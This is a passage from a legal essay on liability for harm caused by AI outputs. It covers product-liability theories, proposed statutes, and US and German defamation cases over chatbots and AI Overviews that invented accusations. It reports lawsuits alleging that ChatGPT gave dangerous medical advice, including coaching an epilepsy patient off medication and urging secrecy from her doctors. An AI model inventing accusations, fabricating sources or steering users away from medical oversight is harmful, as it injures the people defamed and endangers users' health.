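Strict liability could lead the company to a different decision. Assume again that the broad check suppresses 500,000 good answers, and that the company earns only 10 cents from each answer, although users value it at $1. Without the check, a strictly liable company pays victims $500,000 a year. With it, the company bears $170,000, made up of $100,000 for the remaining harms, $20,000 to run the check and $50,000 in lost revenue. It will install the check, although the running cost and the lost value to users exceed the harm prevented by $120,000. Ramakrishnan makes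 this kind of argument for preferring negligence, which takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer.

The calculation depends on the value of a good answer to a user, which is hard to measure, and on how many answers a check would block, which the company knows far more about than the victim does. California's rule, which makes the company prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, seems well suited to such cases.

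### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Geistfeld's July 2026 article *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* begins with a problem in the 1998 Restatement, which treats a malfunction, like a manufacturing defect, as a departure from what the maker evidently intended. This definition works for physical goods. For example, an airbag's maker intends it to inflate when its sensors detect particular conditions. If a crash doesn't meet those conditions and the airbag stays folded, it hasn't malfunctioned, even if the passenger is hurt.

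Developers often define AI safety measures by the result they want, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The safe outcome is then the intended design, so every harm the measure was supposed to prevent counts as a departure from that design, which is a manufacturing defect. This is true even if the developer built the measure carefully and could not have avoided the failure. The developer is therefore strictly liable for anything short of perfection, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

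The invented chatbot shows how the tax would work. Suppose one company installs the source check and reduces its harmful answers from 1,000 to 200, while a competitor installs nothing. The careful company meant its check to stop false answers, so each of the 200 that got through departs from its design. It owes $100,000 for them even if nobody proves that it should have done better. The competitor installed no such check, so its victims have to prove a design defect.

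The competitor may still be liable, because the careful company's check is excellent evidence that a safer design existed. If the competitor's victims prove their case, it owes $500,000. But if the check suppresses too many good answers to pass the risk-utility test, the competitor owes nothing and only the careful company has to pay. The competitor may also avoid paying where victims can't afford the experts needed to prove a design claim.

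Geistfeld's remedy comes from the history of section 402A of the 1965 Restatement. Lawyers widely assume that the section was written with manufacturing defects in mind, which is why the 1998 text could drop the section's consumer expectations test as redundant. Building on work by the law professor Michael Green, Geistfeld argues that the section rested on a kind of warranty in tort law, which sellers couldn't avoid with a disclaimer and which protected people who had no contract with them. Sellers broke this warranty when a product malfunctioned in a way that frustrated consumers' expectations. The malfunction made the product defective, whether or not the product matched its blueprint.

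Under this older rule, a court would ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers don't expect it to be free of risk, so an injury caused by AI is not automatically a malfunction, and the perfection tax disappears. The 200 victims of the careful company would have to show that its chatbot was more dangerous than an adequately warned user would expect.

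This solution is neat and keeps strict liability for real malfunctions, but it depends heavily on what counts as an adequate warning. An on-screen notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't show the homeowner how often it misjudges roofs, and studies have found that warnings have mixed effects on how much people rely on AI answers. If courts accept such a notice as adequate, the company could defeat most claims with a sentence that few users read. A warning not to use the chatbot to decide whether a roof is safe to walk on would justify lower expectations much better.

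Developers could also reduce the problem themselves by specifying performance as a rate, as engineers often do. If a developer specified that its check catches at least 80% of false answers on a stated test, missing one answer would be within the specification, but a check that caught only 50% would depart from it. Lawyers would probably still quote the developer's promises of safe and accurate answers, so the specification would not always protect it.

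### Sharkey's framework and its critics

Sharkey is more interested in Calabresi's question of who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost than in which label fits a false answer. A court can answer that question without tracing how the model produced its output, by asking whether the developer or the user was better placed to prevent the fall. For the false yes, the developer was surely better placed, unless the homeowner ignored a clear instruction to get the roof inspected.

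Lawsuits also produce information. Sharkey compares AI models to medicines, some of whose risks emerge only after sale, when many more kinds of patients take them. The possibility of lawsuits encourages drug companies to keep testing and report new dangers. Sharkey thinks product liability could do the same for AI while regulators are still learning what to require, and should later work alongside regulation.

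The law professor Ryan Abbott prefers negligence for computers that take over tasks from people, partly because strict liability might discourage machines that are safer than humans. Sharkey replies that the dominant test for design defects already resembles negligence. That test would also make a developer responsible for failing to adopt an affordable design that would have slightly reduced the risk to each of a very large number of users.

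Ramakrishnan, the most thorough critic, thinks that product liability may have a role but that negligence should be the main basis for liability. He argues in part that product liability applies only to products that are sold or distributed, so it would not cover harm from a model that a developer uses internally. It also fits poorly when the failure was human. If the developer's staff were supposed to review suspicious use of the model and didn't, the model itself may have no defect.

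He also worries about people who never used the product. Consumer expectations are an odd measure of what the law owes them. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by people injured by a bomb made from fertilizer, partly because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect. The same reasoning could defeat a claim by a passer-by who is hit by a loose panel after a chatbot gives a homeowner bad advice about fixing it. The passer-by never had the chance to read any warning the homeowner may have seen. This is a serious problem for any solution that relies on warning users, including Geistfeld's.

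Ramakrishnan would instead add a malfunction rule to negligence law. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the victim's case would go to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. One version of the rule would cover conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, and another would cover breaches of a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. Jurors could find for the homeowner without hearing from an expert, but they could still find for a developer that had taken reasonable care.

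The two sides disagree most sharply about whether lawsuits would bring dangers to light. Sharkey expects them to, while Ramakrishnan expects developers to avoid looking for dangers that a plaintiff might later use against them. He thinks strict liability would make this worse in one respect, because evidence that its model caused harm would cost a company more. The example of medicines doesn't settle the matter, because drug companies must test their products and report to the Food and Drug Administration whether or not anyone sues, and lawsuits add to those duties. American AI developers have no comparable regulator, and Ramakrishnan concludes that the country urgently needs one, with the power to check that developers investigate risks properly.

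### The American Law Institute's project

Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are also the reporters, or lead drafters, of the American Law Institute's project on rules for harm from AI. The Institute's Council approved the project in October 2024 (American Law Institute, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). It will produce a set of Principles rather than a Restatement because, as Geistfeld said at the time, there wasn't yet enough case law to restate.

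The project covers only bodily injury and property damage and leaves defamation to the separate Restatement project, so it will help the homeowner who fell through the roof but not the roofing firm. The American Law Institute scheduled an online meeting for 26 June 2026 for advisers and members to discuss a draft, according to its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. In July, its newsletter, the *ALI Reporter* (2026), still listed the project as one that members could join.

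The reporters' articles do not bind the Institute, but they suggest which choices will be difficult. Both reporters use expectations of safe performance to identify malfunctions, and neither wants a developer to pay for every harmful answer. Geistfeld would treat a malfunction as a defect for which the developer is strictly liable, whereas Ramakrishnan would treat it mainly as evidence of negligence. Courts will not have to follow whatever the Institute adopts.

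### Whether courts treat a chatbot as a product

The homeowner can't claim either kind of defect unless the chatbot is a product. In *Winter*, the mushroom case, the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. *Unsettled Law* (2024) explains that judges have asked only whether a book is readable, not whether it is accurate. It suggests that chatbots might deserve different treatment because they interact with their users and because users can't see why a model gives a particular answer.

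Sharkey would ask whether the reasons for product liability apply, rather than whether there is a physical object. Developers sell the same general-purpose chatbot to millions of people, and it can cause harm on a huge scale, so it should count as a product. A model that a developer has adapted to imitate one law firm's work looks more like a service.

This creates a problem for the view that each answer is a separate unit, because a model may be mass-produced, but a reply about one homeowner's roof is made to order. If the model is the product, a false reply looks like a design defect. If the reply is the product, the victim has a stronger argument for a manufacturing defect but a weaker argument that there is any product at all.

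The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, in which Judge Conway let the product liability claims proceed in May 2025. She treated the Character.AI chatbot as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it (quoted in McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*).

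The limit matters for false statements because a missing age check is plainly a feature of the app, whereas the sentence "yes, the roof will hold you" looks like an expression within it. The homeowner would have a stronger claim by alleging that the system lacked a source check or never declined to answer, but a court would have to decide whether that claim was really about the design or about the sentence. *Garcia* settled before a jury considered these questions.

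Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one. In lawsuits claiming that social media had harmed young users, a federal judge in California examined the platforms feature by feature and let many of the product claims continue. A California state judge ruled in similar suits that the platforms were not products, partly because each user's experience was different, but allowed negligence claims. In March 2026 a jury in a California social media trial found Instagram and YouTube negligent. Ramakrishnan describes the status of software as unsettled, which still seems fair.

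At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, said she was worried about product liability claims but not defamation claims. Sharkey considers this the most telling moment of the hearing.

### Suits over medical advice

Suits over medical advice avoid one of the roofing firm's main obstacles, because the alleged harm is physical. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* (July 2026) reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in a California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs.

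Another suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon software engineer who had controlled her epilepsy with medication for years. Her parents allege in a wrongful-death claim that OpenAI's GPT-4o drew up a 25-day schedule for coming off the medication and encouraged her to keep it secret from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026).

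The Wan family's argument is an example of how a victim might identify an alternative design without seeing inside a model. They say that OpenAI gave its model a hard limit on copyright but let users override its medical guidance. If that is correct, OpenAI could set firm limits and chose not to set one for medicine. OpenAI could answer that a firm limit on medical topics would deprive other patients of useful information, a loss that counts in the risk-utility calculation. A narrower limit, on plans for stopping prescribed seizure drugs without a doctor, would withhold much less of it.

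These are allegations, and the plaintiffs would also have to prove that the advice caused the harm. An embolism or a seizure can occur without bad advice, and the pastor would have to show that he would have sought care earlier if ChatGPT had answered properly. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

California has grouped several suits over ChatGPT under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". McWaters and Stubblefield see this as a sign that courts are willing to accept product claims against AI platforms. But judges group cases to manage them efficiently, and the group's name doesn't decide whether the chatbot is a product.

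### Proposed legislation

Legislators could settle that question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products. It would create federal claims for design defects, failure to warn and breach of warranty, according to the *Non-Product Defense Case Library*, an anonymous collection of legal notes. It would also cover companies that substantially modify someone else's AI system, and it would ban unreasonable waivers of liability.

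The bill would override state law only where it conflicted with the federal rules. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that states could adopt stronger protection if it was consistent with the aims of preventing harm and holding companies accountable. The homeowner would no longer have to argue that a chatbot is a product, but a design claim would still require comparing the chatbot with a safer alternative.

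The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill for the states. The bill would classify the most advanced AI models as products and treat their developers as manufacturers unless someone else had substantially altered the model. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider its control mechanisms, safety protocols and pre-release testing. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection that a design claim distracts jurors from the developer's conduct, because poor testing would count towards a finding that the model was defective.

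## American defamation suits over invented claims

Whatever Congress decides about product liability, a firm that has lost customers over an AI model's false answer will normally have to sue for libel. American judges have started to rule on such suits, but there are few. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) counted the eighth and ninth.

The significance of a ruling depends on the stage of the case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the suit survives, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. On a motion for summary judgment, the judge reviews this evidence and ends the case if no reasonable jury could find for the side opposing the motion. Only one of these suits is known to have reached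 summary judgment, and the plaintiff lost.

### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, which campaigns for gun owners, had brought the suit against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, the host of a nationally syndicated radio show about guns, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the suit, and the real court filing did not mention him, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

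Riehl was an unusual reader. He sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its media spokesmen, according to Eric Goldman's blog. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things and that the training data for the version he used ended before the foundation filed its suit. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024 and gave no detailed reasons, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. On 19 May 2025, after discovery, she granted OpenAI summary judgment. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists her three grounds, each sufficient on its own: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters could not show fault, and he could not show damages.

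The ground about how a reader would understand the output depends heavily on what Riehl had seen. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not access the internet or open the link he gave it, and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data (Dori, 2025, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*). An expert testified that Riehl's prompting techniques and his choice to ignore those warnings had contributed to the false answer. Cason also relied on the fact that Riehl had not believed the answer.

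Walters compared OpenAI to "the neighborhood gossip" who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. The repetition rule gives that argument some force against a general notice that chatbots make mistakes, but less against a message that the software cannot open a particular document. Cason counted both kinds of warning in OpenAI's favour, so it is hard to tell how she would have ruled if Riehl had seen only the general notice, which is usually the only warning a homeowner asking about a roofer will have seen.

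Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent things. Cason replied that Walters had identified no case in which a publisher was found negligent merely because it knew it could make a mistake. She wrote that such a rule would amount to strict liability. That seems right, because every newspaper knows it will print some errors, and if that knowledge were negligence, a plaintiff could prove fault just by proving an error.

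A plaintiff can still argue that a particular precaution would have prevented a particular kind of error, but Walters didn't. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, while OpenAI offered evidence that it led the industry in reducing mistakes. An expert for Walters might have started by pointing out that ChatGPT told Riehl it could not read the document, then summarized it when he kept asking. If it had kept refusing, it would not have accused anyone. A jury could have considered whether OpenAI could have trained a model to do that in early 2023 without making it useless for other work.

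OpenAI's evidence about leading the industry was also weaker than it sounds. The Georgia test compares a defendant's conduct with the skill and experience that members of its profession normally exercise. In other negligence cases, a court can find a whole trade careless, as the tugboat case showed. A handful of companies make the leading chatbots, and all of them release models that sometimes invent accusations. If courts judge those companies only by their normal practice, few victims will be able to prove negligence.

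Cason also found that Walters was a public figure and so had to prove actual malice. Walters pointed out that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool and knew that it could hallucinate. Cason answered that he had no evidence "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that ChatGPT's answer about him would probably be false.

Damages were the simplest issue. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, which is unsurprising because the only reader knew the claim was false. He could not recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, ABA Journal reports. A letter requesting one would have cost him almost nothing, so the roofing firm would be wise to send one before it sues.

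AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends the result. It gives the example of a journalist who copies a chatbot's libel into an article, and argues that the victim should have a poor chance of winning against the chatbot's maker and a better chance against the newspaper. That division is sensible when a professional stands between the model and the public, but most people who ask a chatbot about a tradesman have no editor and publish nothing.

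### Two suits that produced no ruling on libel

Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft, filed soon after Walters's, arose because Bing confused him with a convicted terrorist. A federal judge in Maryland sent the case to private arbitration in 2024, so there may never be a public decision on whether Bing's answer was libellous. Arbitration normally requires the claimant's agreement, so a roofing firm that has never accepted a chatbot's terms can't be forced into it.

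Battle sued Microsoft, the deployer, although Bing's answers relied on OpenAI's technology. The choice was unusual but made sense, because the mistake seems to have arisen when Bing combined pages about two different men.

Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, before he sued Google, because Meta's chatbot had also placed him at the Capitol riot. They settled four months later, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, and Starbuck later advised Meta on bias in AI. Companies settle for many reasons, including publicity and legal fees, so the settlement is poor evidence of what a court would have decided.

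### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, accusing the company of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years (Starbuck, 2025, *Complaint*). By his account, the false claims began in December 2023, when he learned that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He complained on X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned.

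The suit concerns the 22 later statements, made from August to October 2025. Claims Journal (2026) attributes them to Bard, but Google had replaced Bard with Gemini well before then. Nine of the 22 accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, in one case the rape of a minor. Others said he had a criminal record, and two mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Google doesn't contend that any of these claims are true.

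On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the suit. She ruled on the complaint alone, and Delaware courts ask at that stage whether success is possible rather than probable. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with Volokh, calls the state's pleading rules "unusually permissive". Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Adams noted this in a footnote and took no position on whether such claims are viable, so she did not hold that a chatbot's maker can be liable for libel.

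Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 statements. He alleged that his children and colleagues had received them, and that two strangers had approached him about statements they had received from Google's AI. One of the strangers believed that Starbuck had been at the Capitol riot. He also relied on the chatbot's own output, according to which it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

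Google replied that Starbuck could hardly accuse its AI of constant falsehood and then ask the court to believe this answer. That is a good point, but Adams could not accept it at this stage because she had to draw every reasonable inference in Starbuck's favour. She wrote that the software might have tracked its users, counted them correctly and not been manipulated into the admission. If 2.8 million people had received something false about Starbuck, she could infer that some of them had received the statements in the suit.

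The figure is nearly worthless as evidence. A language model has no access to other people's conversations unless the company connects it to the records, and it will readily produce an exact number when asked for one. Google's own logs, if it has kept them, would be far better evidence. Adams expected that Starbuck might have trouble proving who received the statements, and his lawyer conceded that the two strangers would probably have to testify.

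The chatbot had also generated a statement that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If that were accurate, Google would have defamed Starbuck on purpose. Calvert (2026) singles out this theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Adams called the theory sensational but kept it in the case because, before discovery, she could not rule out that the chatbot understood its own design and had described it correctly.

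Discovery will probably disprove this theory. A model can't review the decisions engineers made while training it, and a user who asks why a chatbot has been lying about him is likely to get a confession. By Starbuck's own account, the software makes up accusations about people and supports them with invented sources, so its accusation against Google's executives is no more reliable than the others.

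His warnings to Google are much better evidence of actual malice, as The Volokh Conspiracy suggested when he sued. The Supreme Court requires a plaintiff to "bring home" the knowledge or recklessness to whoever was responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, that would be a reporter or an editor. No one at Google approved any of the 22 statements, and there is hardly any case law on whose state of mind counts instead.

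Adams held that Starbuck's two letters to Google's legal department were enough for now. Both reached Google before any of the 22 statements appeared. They might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the employees who police the chatbot's output, who might then have done nothing. Google objected that lawyers are not engineers. Adams answered that a team builds and manages such a system, and that she couldn't yet rule out that the legal department was part of it. She also gave some weight to Starbuck's posts on X about Bard, because Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share a design.

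She also counted the made-up sources as support for actual malice. Courts have drawn that inference about people who fabricate a story, because they know that what they made up is false. The inference is much weaker for a model, since its fabrication is not evidence of what any employee knew.

Google relied on *Walters* throughout, but Adams gave several reasons for not following it. Cason had ruled after discovery, with expert testimony that Walters did not rebut. Delaware law does not require that the recipient believed the statement. Walters had only general evidence that ChatGPT makes mistakes, whereas Starbuck alleged specific warnings and a deliberate design. Disclaimers had helped OpenAI, but they could not yet help Google because Starbuck's complaint didn't mention any. Adams declined Google's request to take judicial notice of them, since nothing before her showed which disclaimers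 had appeared, how prominent they were, or whether the people who asked about Starbuck had seen them.

Finally, Google argued that Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume damages in libel cases. Adams found that Starbuck's fear of attack, after death threats and the murder of another conservative activist, was enough of an injury under Tennessee law, so she did not have to choose between the two states' rules.

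Starbuck is still far from winning. At trial he would need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, but he lost 16 months later.

### Keene v. Google

A federal ruling in Illinois seven weeks later deals more directly with the bad-inputs defence. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes it at length. In 1997 James Keene pleaded guilty to conspiring to distribute drugs and was sentenced to ten years. The FBI offered him a pardon if he would gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was convicted, and Keene's conviction no longer stands. Keene's memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

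According to Keene, Google searches in May and June 2025 for his net worth, or for whether he was alive, returned AI Overviews that described him as a prisoner serving life without parole. One added that he had murdered three women, and another placed him in Butner, North Carolina. Relatives, friends and acquaintances saw some of these summaries. Each summary linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claims, and one explicitly attributed the life sentence to Wikipedia.

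Google's software probably mixed up the two men. Hall is serving life without parole and has been held at the federal prison in Butner. A page about Keene is bound to mention Hall, so the software could have taken true statements about the killer and attached them to the informant. The judge did not address how the error arose. If this explanation is right, the case is close to variant (b), in which an accurate page about one roofing firm becomes a false statement about another, though the names Keene and Hall are not similar.

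Google can't blame the volunteers who wrote the Wikipedia page, because they had the facts right. Google's summary attributed a false claim to them. The link to the page made this worse, because a reader who trusts Wikipedia would have thought the claim came from there. Checking the summary against the page it cited would have exposed the error without any outside knowledge of Keene.

Judge Thomas Durkin allowed the suit to proceed on 14 September 2026 over the three summaries that mentioned a life sentence. A fourth, which stated that Keene had been convicted of drug trafficking, is no longer part of the suit, presumably because his guilty plea made it close enough to the truth.

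Google argued that anyone could have clicked the link and discovered the mistake. Durkin answered that linking to a correct source doesn't cure a libel. He wrote that many ordinary users would see no reason to check, and that a citation suggests no further research is needed. Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues rarely checked citations, which supports his view of how users behave.

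He also distinguished *Walters*. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot, knew that it made things up and received several signs that this answer was unreliable. Someone who types a name into Google wants facts, and Durkin quoted the company's description of search as a way to find "relevant and reliable information". On this reasoning, the same sentence could be libelous at the top of a page of search results but not in a chat window. That distinction may be fair to the users of 2023, but it will become harder to defend as people take to chatbots the questions they once put to search engines. The chatbot on a home-repair website already falls somewhere between the two.

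According to the legal news service Mealey's, in *Google* (2026), Google told a federal judge in Illinois in January that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts. Keene disputed that there were any, replying that his lawyer had run test searches and seen none. Durkin left the disagreement for later and analysed the case as if there were no disclaimer.

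This ruling also addressed only the complaint. But federal courts require a claim to be plausible, a stricter standard than Delaware's, and Durkin did give his views on how an ordinary reader understands an AI Overview. Keene's case is therefore somewhat better authority than Starbuck's on that point.

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. The only detailed account is *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from the small website Bot Mutiny. He alleges that he complained to Google three times in 2025, and that Google privately apologized and blamed an unknown error by its AI. He says that on 15 June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence in Butner. Later summaries called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and one reported a weapons conspiracy. Keene says that he never sold guns and was never charged with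 a weapons offence.

The site reports that Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. Of the new statements, the Butner claim helps him most, because it repeats a falsehood Google had apologized for a year earlier. Nobody seems to have warned Google about the gun claim, so it is closer to a fresh invention. "Kingpin" is arguably just an exaggeration about a man who admitted a drug conspiracy.

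The apology shows that someone at Google knew the claim was false, but a support employee who sends an apology may have no power to change the summaries. Keene will have to find out in discovery who received his complaints and whether they could have blocked the claim. He might then argue that a company is reckless if it accepts complaints but gives the people who answer them no power to act on them.

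The amount sought in the complaint is given as at least $2.5 million in the opening pages but as "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas, in later passages. Google had not answered the complaint by mid-October.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Starbuck and Keene depend on notice because public figures have to prove actual malice. Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar installer, probably doesn't have to prove it, and its case is the most similar to the roofing firm's.

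Sales staff at a Minnesota solar company noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers told them that they had backed out after Google searches led them to believe the company had settled a suit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The state had never sued the company. Volokh noted that four of its officers, whom some of the AI-generated summaries named, are also suing Google.

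These facts supply most of what Walters's case lacked. The readers were strangers with no reason to doubt the answer, they acted on it, and the company lost business. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) stresses that Wolf River can show a quantifiable loss. The company put the loss at $24.7 million for 2024 alone in a letter it served on Google with the complaint.

The estimate is Wolf River's own, and Google will dispute it. Customers also cancel solar contracts because of the price or a change of mind. If, for example, 60 customers cancelled and only 20 can testify that they had read the summary, Wolf River will have to persuade a jury that the other 40 cancelled because of it, perhaps by comparing its cancellations with those of earlier years.

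Much of the suit so far has been a dispute over which court should hear it. Google moved it from Minnesota's courts to a federal court, which large defendants usually prefer. A defendant has 30 days to do this after learning that the case qualifies, and Google learned from the letter about the $24.7 million, on 14 March 2025, that the sum was large enough. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled in January 2026 that Google had acted too late and sent the case back to state court. No court seems to have ruled since then on whether the summary was libellous.

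When a court reaches that question, Wolf River will have to show what a reasonable company would have done differently, which Walters failed to do. An expert could run the summary and the four pages Google cited through a citation check of the kind available in September 2024 and show the jury the results.

### Grybniak v. Google and X

Sergii Grybniak filed both of the suits that Volokh counted in June, and they concern exaggeration rather than pure invention. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud and of selling digital tokens without registering them. The tokens raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors. A federal court found that he had broken the registration rules but left the fraud allegations for trial. He then settled without admitting anything and paid a $100,000 penalty.

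Grybniak sued over answers from Google's AI and from Grok, the chatbot on X, saying that a federal court had ruled against him on fraud or deceptive conduct. Volokh comments that the part of the answers about the SEC seems quite true, but the part about a court ruling seems wrong. Grybniak says the answers continued after he told both companies about the mistake.

Every document behind those answers was public, official and apparently accurate. The companies can reasonably argue that the difference between an accusation and a finding hardly matters here, since a reader may think no better of a man who paid a regulator $100,000 after it accused him of fraud than of one whom a court found liable. The settlement also barred him from violating parts of the antifraud laws, so a layperson could easily misread it. But a newspaper that reported an accusation as a finding could be sued.

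### Damages and data suppliers

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have awarded damages for a false statement by an AI model. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) reported in February that early results favoured developers. Courts have since allowed Starbuck and Keene to continue their suits, but neither has proved their claims.

None of these plaintiffs has sued a data supplier either, because nobody had written a false page for which they could be sued. Battle, Wolf River, Keene and Grybniak all complain about answers that distorted accurate pages. ChatGPT had not read the lawsuit it described to Riehl, and Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented its sources.

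False answers caused by bad data, as in variant (a) of the roofing example, may be common but rarely reach court. A person libeled by a web page can sue its author, and a lawyer would hesitate to add the chatbot's owner, because Section 230 protects the owner best when the chatbot repeats someone else's statement. Still, the cases suggest that blaming the data won't help a company much against the claims that victims have brought.

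| Case and stage | Publication | Belief | Fault | Notice | Disclaimers | Source of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*: OpenAI won after discovery | One journalist | He didn't believe it | Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice | He never asked for a correction | Helped OpenAI | Invented; ChatGPT couldn't open the lawsuit |
| *Battle v. Microsoft*: in arbitration | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling | Accurate pages about two men, merged |
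| *Starbuck v. Meta*: settled | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling | Not established |
| *Starbuck v. Google*: survived a motion to dismiss | Inferred, partly from the chatbot's own figure | Not required in Delaware | Actual malice, still to be proved | Letters and posts may support actual malice | Left until after discovery | Invented, with invented sources, he alleges |
| *Keene v. Google*: survived in part, complaint amended | Family, friends and acquaintances, he alleges | An ordinary reader could take it as fact | Actual malice, still to be proved | Three complaints and an apology, he alleges | The parties dispute whether any appeared | A Wikipedia page that didn't contain the claim |
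| *Wolf River v. Google*: back in state court | Customers, it alleges | Some cancelled contracts, it alleges | Probably negligence; no ruling | No ruling | No ruling | Pages that reported no suit against it, it alleges |
| *Grybniak v. Google* and *v. X*: filed in 2026 | No known ruling | No known ruling | No known ruling | He says he told both companies | No known ruling | Accurate official documents, overstated |

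## Court rulings outside the United States

German courts have ruled on false AI answers faster than American ones, mainly because a victim in Germany can ask for an interim injunction. This is an order to stop, which a court can grant on documents and sworn statements before any full trial. A campaign group obtained one against xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, seven weeks after a false post appeared. Two publishers obtained one against Google in a little over four months. Deciding which American court should hear Wolf River Electric's suit took longer than that.

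### Two publishers and a scam

The publishers are a Munich house, which has twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam, when someone typed the shop's name. On 20 January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps, demands for payments customers had already made and frequent changes of name, and ended with advice on what to do. A search six days later produced a similar text that also accused the firm of sending bills based on telephone calls that had never taken place.

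The overviews linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with. PPC Land reports that the German publishers' and booksellers' association confirmed this in a sworn statement. The first source cited in both overviews was a law firm's article that warned readers about someone else and did not mention the publishers. This is close to variant (b) of the roofing example.

The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyer then used. Eight days later the search still returned much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later versions of the overview dropped the accusations and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

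Google argued that this change made an order unnecessary. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached, and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again. On 28 May the court banned eight statements about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

### Why the overview was Google's own statement

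German law on injunctions separates direct interferers, who violate someone's rights by their own acts, from indirect interferers, who only contribute to a violation. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice treated search engines as indirect interferers. It reasoned that people could not sensibly use the internet without them, and that a search company has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists. The company therefore has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. Google asked the Munich court to apply the same rule to the overview.

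The court refused because it regarded the overview as Google's own statement, not just a list of pages. Google's software had answered the question with a yes, sorted the material under its own headings, such as the features of the suspected scam, and told readers how to respond.

The judges gave most weight to the claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, which were that the publishers were connected with the other companies and often changed their name. The pages' writers had not made these claims, so someone else must have.

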